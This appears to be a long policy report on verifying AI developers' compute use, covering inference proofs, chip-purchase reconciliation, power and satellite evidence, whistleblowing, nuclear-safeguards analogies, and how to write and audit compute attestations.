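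Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load, so proving every reply would be far too expensive. At the higher figure, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 9 per cent to the cost of serving customers, and proving one in 10,000 would add about 1 per cent, which is close to Cankaya's targets.

One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, so it could produce 3,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in less than eight hours. If the verifier chose the replies to be proved at random and every proof succeeded, it could be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of all replies were false.

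FlashProve is still a prototype, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the running code matches the version it has proved correct. The proofs also cover only inference, so an auditor could use them to confirm what a company said about serving its customers, but not what its other chips were doing.

### Trade secrets

Companies and governments may object more to revealing confidential information than to the cost of these checks. An auditor who reads research code could learn methods that took years to develop, and one who re-runs a job may need access to the model itself. Even power readings can reveal some information about a job.

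War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares checking reported compute with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped, but they were also an opportunity to spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

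The article argues that AI monitoring faces the same trade-off. More evidence gives the verifier greater confidence but may reveal strategically valuable information. Better AI makes the trade-off worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

The designs described above address this by limiting the information that leaves the facility. Under MIRI's design, the verifier receives hashes and a short result, and the plaintext stays with the operator. Under Lucid's, the verifier doesn't need the model or customers' unencrypted data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes reducing the exposure by exempting small-scale computing.

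These replies are stronger for routine checks than for disputes. If a re-run fails, the verifier will want to know why, and the reason may be in the code the company most wants to protect. Cankaya points out that even a deliberate fault can leak one bit of information to the verifier, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

### The claim of a 6 per cent error

Dean and Larsen doubt that their basic method of logging and classifying jobs could verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent "even under significant adversarial pressure".

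The figure therefore assumes that companies adopt the stronger measures and that these work against people trying to defeat them. It is a rough estimate, and nobody appears to have tested it since it was published on 17 November 2026.

An error of this size matters for the limits that Dean and Larsen want to verify. Suppose a company reports spending 20 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, but the error hides another 6 per cent spent on the same work. The true share would be 26 per cent, almost a third more than reported. On the invented developer's full fleet, the same error could hide a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting a little over three months.

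A company could test the claim with a planned exercise. One team would hide or mislabel jobs of known size, and an auditor who didn't know where they were would try to find them. The share of GPU-hours the auditor missed would be the measured error. The exercise should include work bought from other companies and capabilities research described as something else, the two loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen.

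Published classifier tests can't replace this exercise. Weiss and Kimpson measured how well a program recognised certain types of work, but the 6 per cent figure depends on how much compute an auditor would miss across a whole company.

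## How to look for compute that was not reported

Deliberately hiding jobs of known size would test what an auditor misses on known machines, but it wouldn't reveal machines the company never mentioned. An auditor samples jobs from the company's log, challenges chips in its inventory and visits the sites it describes. If the company leaves out a whole data hall, the hall's jobs, chips and entry records are all missing, so the remaining records still agree with one another.

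*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking how known data centres are used from checking that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A verifier searching for hidden compute needs evidence that other people hold, or that the company produced for another purpose, such as its financial accounts. The table lists this evidence roughly in the order a verifier would use it, starting with records that cover many chips with little effort.

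| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and serial numbers | Chip makers and distributors | Chips the company bought | Chips bought in another name |
| Cloud contracts and leases | Cloud providers and landlords | Rented chips and floor space | What the chips did |
| Capital spending and depreciation | The company and its financial auditor | Money spent on hardware | Chip models and locations |
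| Electricity connections | Utilities | An upper limit on the chips at a site | Power generated on site |
| Satellite and thermal images | Governments and image companies | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Small sites, and who the tenants are |
| Suppliers' records | Makers of servers, network and cooling equipment | Equipment that a cluster needs | Second-hand equipment |
| Inspections | Inspectors | Chips actually in the building | Sites nobody thinks of visiting |
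| Whistleblowers | Staff and contractors | Potentially any of the above | Anything nobody reports |

### Starting with the chip makers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and distributed training could let many sites train a model together. Few companies make advanced chips, so a verifier can establish where the chips are on a given date and track them from then on.

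In 2024, American investigators began looking into possible export violations involving Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, and in May 2025 they asked the chip maker Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Indirect sales matter because a chip maker may sell to a server manufacturer, whose own records are then needed to identify the final buyer.

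Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. American and Singaporean officials also carried out an on-site inspection and interviewed the chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist in November 2026, a year and a half after asking for the records. It cited a risk that the company would divert chips rather than a finding that it had. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Even with a named suspect and the seller's records, investigators may need a long time to establish where chips went.

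### Reconciling purchases with declared chips

The invented developer's report covers 200,000 owned and 180,000 rented H100-equivalents. Suppose a verifier obtains sales records for the owned chips and subtracts those that the developer no longer has or hasn't yet received. The last column gives each figure's standard deviation, a measure of its typical error.

| Item | H100-equivalents | Standard deviation |
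|---|---|---|
| Bought | 330,000 | 3,300 |
| Less resold | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| Less retired | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| Less in transit | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected on hand | 280,000 | 6,300 |
| Declared | 200,000 | 0 |
| Gap | 80,000 | 6,300 |

The gap consists of the 60,000 chips in the colocation hall and the 20,000 newly delivered ones. A verifier could have found the gap without knowing that the hall existed. It doesn't include the joint venture's 40,000 chips, because the developer didn't buy them in its own name.

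If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6,300 chips. The gap of 80,000 is far too large to be a counting error, but a gap of 5,000 could be one.

Suppose the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution and the verifier accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The verifier should then investigate any measured gap above 1.645 × 6,300, or about 10,400 chips. The true gap has to be about twice as large, or 20,800 chips, to have a 95 per cent chance of being investigated. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 20,800 chips could perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The check could therefore miss a run six times the EU's threshold, although it would probably detect a gap large enough to reach California's threshold in the same time.

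Better records of retired chips would help most, because uncertainty in that count contributes about half of the combined variance. If recyclers' certificates with serial numbers reduced the error in the count from 4,500 chips to 900, the smallest reliably detectable gap would fall from 20,800 chips to about 14,900. Matching every serial number would help even more, because it would give the verifier a list of specific chips to ask about.

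The stated errors don't account for a missing source. If a distributor sold the developer 50,000 chips and the verifier never saw the distributor's books, the total would be 50,000 too low, however small the stated errors. A verifier should also count each chip model separately before converting to H100-equivalents, so that a mistaken conversion ratio doesn't distort several lines at once.

### Contracts and accounts

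Cloud contracts and leases record the chips that the developer uses but doesn't own. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting 180,000 H100s all year would cost about $3.2 billion, which a financial auditor should notice. The joint venture's accounts and the partnership agreement would show the developer's right to use the venture's 40,000 chips.

Contracts can change before the chips are used. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in November 2026, after American officials raised concerns. A verifier who had counted the announced lease would have credited Tencent with capacity it never received. Invoices and payments are better evidence that a lease took effect.

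Capital spending gives a rougher check on owned chips. Suppose the developer's accounts include computing equipment that cost $11.2 billion, and each H100-equivalent cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network. The money would have bought 280,000, which is 80,000 more than the developer declared. At $45,000 each the gap would be 49,000, and at $35,000 it would be 120,000. The verifier could tell from the accounts that some chips were undeclared, but would need the invoices to work out how many.

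A verifier can use a developer's accounts to test its claim that chips are gone. When a company scraps equipment, it should remove the original cost from its books. If the developer says it retired 18,000 chips but their cost of $720 million is still on the books, the verifier should ask to see them. The lack of a depreciation charge, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, is weaker evidence that the chips are gone, because a chip can keep working after the company has written off its full cost.

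Rahman thinks financial and procurement records are especially well suited to uncovering distributed training, which needs more hardware than the same run in one place. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over very small sites would take several billion dollars of equipment, and expects purchases of that size by a private company in a market economy to be easy to detect.

### Converting megawatts to chips

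A utility's records can reveal a large cluster whatever name is on the chip invoices. To convert a site's power into chips, the verifier has to allow for cooling and for equipment other than AI servers:

H100s = site power ÷ cooling and power overhead × share used by AI servers ÷ power per H100

Suppose the developer declares 200,000 H100s at its own site, which draws a steady 400 megawatts. Assume the site draws 1.25 watts for every watt its computing equipment uses, AI servers use 95 per cent of that equipment's electricity, and each H100, including its share of the server, uses 1.3 kilowatts. The site could then run about 234,000 H100s, or 34,000 more than the developer declared. The table changes one assumption at a time.

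| Assumption | H100-equivalents the site could run |
|---|---|
| As above | 234,000 |
| Site draws 1.35 watts per watt of computing equipment | 217,000 |
| Site draws 1.15 watts per watt of computing equipment | 254,000 |
| B200 chips at 1.8 kilowatts each | 383,000 |
| A100 chips at 0.8 kilowatts each | 120,000 |

Even assuming the least efficient cooling in the table, the site draws enough power for 17,000 undeclared H100s, which would justify an inspection. But the estimates under the two cooling assumptions differ by about 38,000 H100s, more than the 32,500 needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Without a reading of the cooling load, power records couldn't rule out a run of that size.

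The chip model matters more than the cooling. If the developer had replaced some of its H100s with B200s, it could have gained a lot of computing speed for little extra power. Delivery records that name the chip model would therefore make the power figure much more useful.

An investigator can use the same conversion to check a lease. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia. If all of that power were available for AI servers, it could run about 53,000 H100s. The investigator could compare this figure with the number of chips shipped to the site, but would need every other lease before drawing any conclusion about the company's total.

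A utility's meter doesn't record power from gas turbines beside the data centre, so a verifier should also check fuel deliveries and generator permits.

### Satellite images and Epoch AI's tracking

Rahman argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because satellites can photograph the building and its power use is too large to conceal. Thermal images can add evidence that a data centre is running, since almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. These methods don't work on sites small enough to resemble ordinary business premises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists satellite images and open-source information among the less robust supplements to its six layers of verification.

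The hypothetical developer's colocation hall would be fairly easy to see because its 60,000 H100s would need about 100 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Identifying the developer as the tenant would be harder, because the building could look the same with another company's chips inside.

Epoch AI tracks large data centres and estimates which companies use the world's AI chips. ChinaTalk used Epoch's data to count about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at tracked sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. The tenants of these sites are probably Chinese. Outsiders can therefore notice a very large expansion within months, though they may have to infer who the tenants are.

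Estimates of a company's total compute are harder to use as a check on an attestation. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers would have to be accurate to within about 5 per cent for the smallest fleet and 2 per cent for the largest to rule out an undisclosed run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Public estimates are unlikely to be that precise. For example, ChinaTalk considerably lowered its estimate of how much compute China rents abroad after changing its model. Epoch AI's figures could reveal that a company had declared only half its chips, but not that it had left out one hall in fifty. The figures also omit any site that Epoch AI's researchers haven't found.

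### Suppliers, inspectors and insiders

The makers of a cluster's servers, optical cables, switches, transformers and pumps keep sales records, as chip makers do. These records can reveal chips that a company obtained through an intermediary. If a developer declared 200,000 chips but bought enough network equipment for 280,000, it might be planning an expansion or have an undeclared data hall. The delivery addresses would help the verifier find out which.

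Inspectors can then count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests they also install cameras to check that declared chips don't leave the building between visits. Rahman recommends short-notice visits, known as challenge inspections, and cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites as a precedent. Finding even one small site in a distributed training network could give inspectors the records they need to find the rest.

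Staff may know about a site that does not appear in any supplier's records. If each person who knows about a hidden cluster has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report that year is 18 per cent with 20 people and 87 per cent with 200. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how the chance rises with the number of people. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work best against distributed training because it needs people to install and maintain machines at many sites.

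Money and legal protection could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a similar programme for illegal chip exports. Rahman also proposes one for unauthorised training runs. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the same percentages would give at most $300,000 to someone who might be risking their career. A law that relies on rewards would need larger penalties or a separate fund.

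### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly claimed that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi K3 model, "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training (Stan, 2026, *White House*). American rules bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

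Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) reports that Kratsios did not publicly present his evidence. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he didn't name a data centre or give a number of chips, so those remarks aren't enough to estimate how large a model the servers could have trained. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately respond.

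Moonshot might have lawfully rented remote access to GB300 servers in Thailand even if it could not lawfully have bought them, because the American rule on rented compute did not take effect until November.

UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe* reports that sources told CNBC about talks to rent clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe, mainly for inference. This is evidence that Moonshot wanted such chips, but it doesn't show that Moonshot used any in Thailand.

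A separate claim followed in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens*, Bloomberg had found filings with Beijing regulators about a contract, signed in August, for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The filings listed the servers as located in China and worth $64.8 million. Moonshot disputed the filings' accuracy, and after Bloomberg contacted the company, the filings no longer mentioned Moonshot.

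These filings can't confirm Kratsios's claim, because they concern a different country and a later date. The cluster they describe is also small. With eight chips per server running at the speed of B200s, it would perform about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold.

ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that suggests six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of Blackwell chips. Even if DePue is right, a developer could have rented the chips lawfully, and the analysis wouldn't show where the chips were.

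The Thai allegation is plausible but has not been publicly proven. To test it, an investigator would need the serial numbers of GB300s delivered to Thailand, the data centre's customer contracts, and job records for the months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

### Rahman's countermeasures

Rahman assessed six ways to detect or prevent distributed training on small, unregistered sites and recommended four. The ratings below are Rahman's judgements of how well each would work.

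| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman rejected limiting internet speeds because it would burden the public far too much, and monitoring internet traffic because most of it is encrypted. A register of chips works better because distributed training is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. The register's main gap is older chips, many of which can't be fitted with location checks and will remain useful for years.

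The memory rule would change the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, under which countries register clusters faster than 16 H100s. A model in training has to fit in the memory of the chips that work closely together, so memory limits its size. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could fall just below the speed threshold and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

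Rahman would therefore also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would have to register. In Rahman's model, the memory limit reduces the largest AI model that an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train an AI model of the same quality, and an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

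The extra cost alone might not deter a rich developer. The additional sites may matter more, because each one needs purchases, premises and people that could reveal it. Rahman's numbers are also quite uncertain, because the main efficiency factors behind them come from experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters trained at no more than 16 sites.

Rahman expects the memory rule to be little burden, partly because an ordinary server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. But eight B200s are as fast as about 18 H100s, so a single newer server would have to be registered for its speed alone. Regulators would have to raise both limits as chips improve, or else register a growing number of organisations that could never train a frontier model.

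### How nuclear inspectors began looking for undeclared activity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the same problem with uranium and plutonium. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Nuclear accountants call any difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for" and compare it with the measurement error, much as in the chip reconciliation above.

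For decades, nuclear inspectors in practice concentrated on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA responded by also looking for signs of undeclared activity. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it give inspectors wider access and more information, including on research and the manufacture of certain equipment.

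For a state with a standard safeguards agreement but no additional protocol, the IAEA normally reports only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Where the protocol is in force and the evidence is good enough, it can extend that conclusion to all nuclear material in the state. A compute verifier could likewise state whether its conclusion covers only declared chips or all chips.

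Enriching uranium can leave tiny particles that nuclear inspectors collect on swabs and analyse later, sometimes after the equipment has gone. Training a model leaves no comparable trace in the building for compute verifiers to find. Someone can also use chips remotely from another continent, whereas a state that wants to enrich uranium needs physical control of the material.

The amount that matters also changes faster for compute than for nuclear material. The IAEA bases its detection goals on fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the 20,800 chips that the reconciliation might miss could do next year what about 62,000 can do today. A verifier would have to keep making its count more accurate to maintain the same assurance.

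Advanced AI chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect. Only a few factories make the chips, and they can give each one a serial number, while many countries have uranium ore.

Verifiers could also handle refusals to cooperate the way they are handled in nuclear non-proliferation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests presuming that a party that refuses has broken the rules, or making refusal itself a violation. But IAEA inspectors work under agreements that states have signed, and no equivalent agreement gives anyone the right to search a data centre for undeclared chips.

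### When more assurance exposes more secrets

An article in War on the Rocks considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitor would then learn how quickly the other state could mobilise its compute, and perhaps which sites do military work.

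Even a series of short attestations could reveal the pace of a developer's experiments. Combined with satellite images, power data and hiring records, they might reveal its schedule for new models. Governments also have to consider what a rival could infer with future AI systems from data the rival stores today. Removing detail from attestations protects these secrets but leaves more uncertainty, which opponents of an agreement could use to demand more intrusive checks.

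A War on the Rocks article proposes a design requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. The article acknowledges that whether this can work for frontier compute against a hostile state is still conjecture.

Sensitive information is easier to protect when checking whether all chips were reported than when checking what a training run did, because counting chips doesn't require access to code or models. A chip maker and a developer could compare their lists of serial numbers with a cryptographic protocol that reveals only how many don't match. Hashing the serial numbers wouldn't be enough to hide them, because someone could hash every possible number and look for matches.

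Under US-Russian nuclear arms treaties, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. A data centre operator could similarly screen off its cabling and network equipment while inspectors counted chips. But the number of chips might also be secret, and inspectors looking for an undeclared hall would need access to rooms the operator hadn't prepared for them.

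## How to write and judge an attestation of compute

After counting the chips and testing the logs, a verifier has to state the result in words that others can rely on. Readers' most common mistake is assuming that a clean audit opinion covers the whole company.

### Why a narrow boundary leaves the opinion clean

As in a SOC 2 report, management chooses the boundary and the auditor gives an opinion only on what is inside it. If the hypothetical developer limits its statement to 380,000 of its 500,000 H100-equivalents and has good evidence for those, the auditor has no reason to object to leaving out the other 120,000.

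If the developer instead included the joint venture's 40,000 chips in the boundary and its partner then refused to show the auditor the job logs, evidence would be missing inside the boundary. The auditor would have to qualify the opinion, so the developer would get a worse result despite disclosing more.

ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, allows four kinds of conclusion.

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | How it could arise for the invented developer |
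|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material error | The statement covers 380,000 chips, and the auditor confirms them |
| Qualified | An error or a lack of evidence is material but confined to part of the statement | The partner withholds the joint venture's logs |
| Adverse | Errors are material and affect the statement as a whole | The developer claims to cover "all our compute" but omits 120,000 chips |
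| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that the auditor can't reach a conclusion | The partner and the cloud provider both withhold records, which affects 220,000 of 420,000 chips |

The clean and adverse examples involve the same 380,000 chips. The auditor's conclusion changes because the developer claimed to cover all its compute.

An auditor has some influence over the boundary. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to consider, before accepting the work, whether the work has a rational purpose and whether the criteria are suitable. Criteria are incomplete if they leave out factors that could reasonably affect the intended users' decisions. An auditor who knew that a regulator would use the statement to rule out undisclosed training could therefore refuse to report on 380,000 chips alone.

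### Reasonable and limited assurance

A reader also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and reports only that it found nothing to suggest a material error.

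For the colocation hall, limited assurance might involve interviewing the site manager and reading the electricity bills. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also match serial numbers on the floor to purchase records and inspect a sample of jobs. Limited assurance is weak support for a claim that no undisclosed training took place, because anyone concealing a training run would try to make sure that the auditor found nothing.

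An auditor can give reasonable assurance on the number of chips and limited assurance on what those chips did, provided the report makes clear which level applies to each claim. Neither level is a guarantee or corresponds to a fixed percentage.

The word "material" also needs a definition. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 per cent of a headline figure. For this developer, 5 per cent would be 25,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 117 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An auditor of compute should instead start from the training run that the statement is meant to rule out and calculate how many chips or GPU-hours it would need.

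### What the statement has to contain

A statement that supports a claim about undisclosed training needs six things.

1. A reconciliation to the whole company's inventory. The developer compares the chips in the statement with everything it has bought, rented or received, and explains any difference.
2. Every exclusion, with its size and the reason for it. "Certain facilities are out of scope" is useless to a reader, who can do the arithmetic if the developer gives the figure of 60,000 H100-equivalents.
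3. Affiliates and rented compute. This includes subsidiaries, joint ventures, cloud contracts, and training data that other companies' models generated.
4. A period without gaps. If the developer reported on the first and third quarters of a year but not the second, 91 days would be unaccounted for.
5. An error range in chips and GPU-hours, along with the largest training run that could fit inside it.
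6. An explicit claim about training outside the boundary, with the evidence for it. A developer without such evidence should state that it makes no claim.

A developer is most likely to leave out the last item, because it is the hardest to prove and a lie about it is the most easily caught.

### A one-paragraph attestation

The invented developer might publish this statement, with a clean opinion and reasonable assurance from its auditor:

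> Between 1 January and 31 March 2026, our training and research clusters comprised 380,000 H100-equivalents. We carried out no undisclosed training run of more than 10^26 operations on these clusters.

A reader can infer that the clusters were about that size and that no such run took place on them alone, but not that the developer had no other chips. The 100,000 installed chips that the statement doesn't cover could have performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in those 90 days.

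The words "on these clusters" leave another gap. If the developer had split one run between the reported clusters and the colocation hall, with 9 × 10^25 operations in each, the run would have totalled 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The statement would still have been true, because the reported clusters would have performed fewer than 10^26 of them.

The developer could close both gaps with a longer statement:

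> Between 1 January and 31 March 2026, we and our affiliates had the right to use 500,000 H100-equivalents, measured by 16-bit peak speed: 200,000 at our own site, 180,000 rented from a cloud provider, 60,000 in a colocation hall, 40,000 in a joint venture and 20,000 delivered but not installed. We matched them to suppliers' serial numbers, contracts and our accounts. The uninstalled chips stayed under the auditor's seal throughout. We excluded test machines in our offices, which total at most 500 H100-equivalents, because each site is too small to justify a visit. With 95 per cent confidence overall, our inventory omits at most 5,000 further H100-equivalents, and at most 12 million GPU-hours inside it are unconfirmed or wrongly described. We used no other compute to develop models, and bought no training data generated by other companies' models. The auditor tested these claims against our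 payments to cloud and data suppliers. Apart from the runs listed in the annex, none of our training runs in this period used more than 10^26 operations on any compute. The capacity we could not account for could have performed at most 8.5 × 10^25 operations, running at half its peak 8-bit speed.

The final figure comes from adding up everything the developer couldn't rule out over the 90 days.

| Source of doubt | GPU-hours |
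|---|---|
| 5,000 chips possibly missing from the inventory | 10.8 million |
| 500 chips in excluded test machines | 1.1 million |
| Hours unconfirmed or wrongly described | 12.0 million |
| Total | 23.9 million |

At half of an H100's 8-bit peak, 23.9 million GPU-hours are enough for 8.5 × 10^25 operations, so the claim holds with a small margin. This assumption of half the 8-bit peak is deliberately unfavourable to the developer. At 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the total would be 3.4 × 10^25. That is still above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the same evidence could not support a claim about runs of that size.

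The claim also holds for only one quarter. If the developer published three consecutive statements like this one, the unexplained capacity would add up to about 2.6 × 10^26 operations over nine months, enough for a slow run above the limit. To rule that out, the developer would need to reduce the doubtful hours by almost two-thirds or support the claim with evidence that spans all three quarters.

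These figures are hard to achieve. The 12 million doubtful hours are 1.2 per cent of what the 480,000 installed chips could provide, compared with the 5 per cent residual in the earlier example. Dean and Larsen hope to achieve an error of about 6 per cent, which on this fleet would be 62 million GPU-hours, or 2.2 × 10^26 operations under the same unfavourable assumption. A developer whose evidence has an error that large should keep the wide boundary and make a weaker claim, for example that it carried out no undisclosed run above 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

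### Who could audit it

An audit of compute needs people who can count hardware and test financial records, as large accounting firms can, and others who can tell what a training job did, as AI evaluators can. Existing laws and pledges mostly concern evaluators.

California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would create a state register where AI auditors enrol and people can report auditors' misconduct. The register would help readers of a developer's attestation find out who the auditor is. But the proposal covered people who assess AI systems and models, and enrolling would not require an auditor to count chips.

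Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks. When an audit duty, such as one under Illinois' SB 315, is tied to a developer's own safety framework, the auditor has to check compute only if that framework includes a promise about it. A regulator could extend such an audit to the chip inventory by requiring safety frameworks to include a promise about that inventory.

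The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, has four layers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None requires an inventory of compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories can choose their own auditors and that there is no common testing method.

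The Accord's controls would still be hard to audit without an inventory. An auditor who didn't know about the colocation hall could find that every control worked, yet miss a model trained there with no controls.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, could also serve as auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to hosting such evaluators. Their role is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. This role does not include counting chips, but a developer could add that by making a commitment about compute.

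METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The exceptions to this access include customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, but not compute records, so METR might be able to see a compute inventory. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

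In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A compute auditor should have at least the same right, because no one else can check a conclusion that rests on a redacted chip count.

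Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. His objection is strong for judgements about models and research, which need scarce expertise, but matching serial numbers is easier to divide among ordinary audit staff.

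Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, naming five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The principles don't include a compute inventory, but evaluators would need one to check that a company had waited.

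OpenAI's data centre commitments may help in a smaller way. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company will publish construction plans and stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections. That should make its new sites easier to find, though it won't reveal how many chips are in them.

### The auditor's independence

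Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is both a leader in the AI race and preparing to sell shares. The concern with an attestation is that the developer chooses the auditor, pays the auditor and controls the auditor's access.

Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR, in the highest, does not. A reader should therefore find out which terms applied before giving an outside assessment much weight.

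An auditor may also have worked on the system it reviews. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's paper on securing exported AI hardware, discloses that the firm's security team is the US-approved security consultant for one GPU deployment the paper cites. While at another firm, the team also helped design the environment behind a compute framework the paper cites. Disclosing this is good practice and doesn't suggest anything was wrong. But a firm that designed a developer's logging system should not attest that the logs are complete.

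A government body could avoid the problem of fees, because the developer would not be paying it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends giving the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside frontier companies. Those staff would still depend on the developer's cooperation unless the law gave them a right to records.

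### What follows from a false statement

Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures into SB 53's risk frameworks first. A false disclosure could then carry a penalty under existing law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If the framework promised an accurate compute report every two weeks, a knowingly false report could violate that prohibition.

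The penalty would be small compared with the value of the chips. Even if each of 26 false reports in a year counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $26 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the invented developer's 500,000 chips would rent for about $2.2 billion a quarter.

The next step in Dean and Larsen's plan is financial filings, where false statements carry more serious penalties. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company personally certify its periodic reports, and can face prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A privately held developer doesn't file such reports, so this step would not cover every company.

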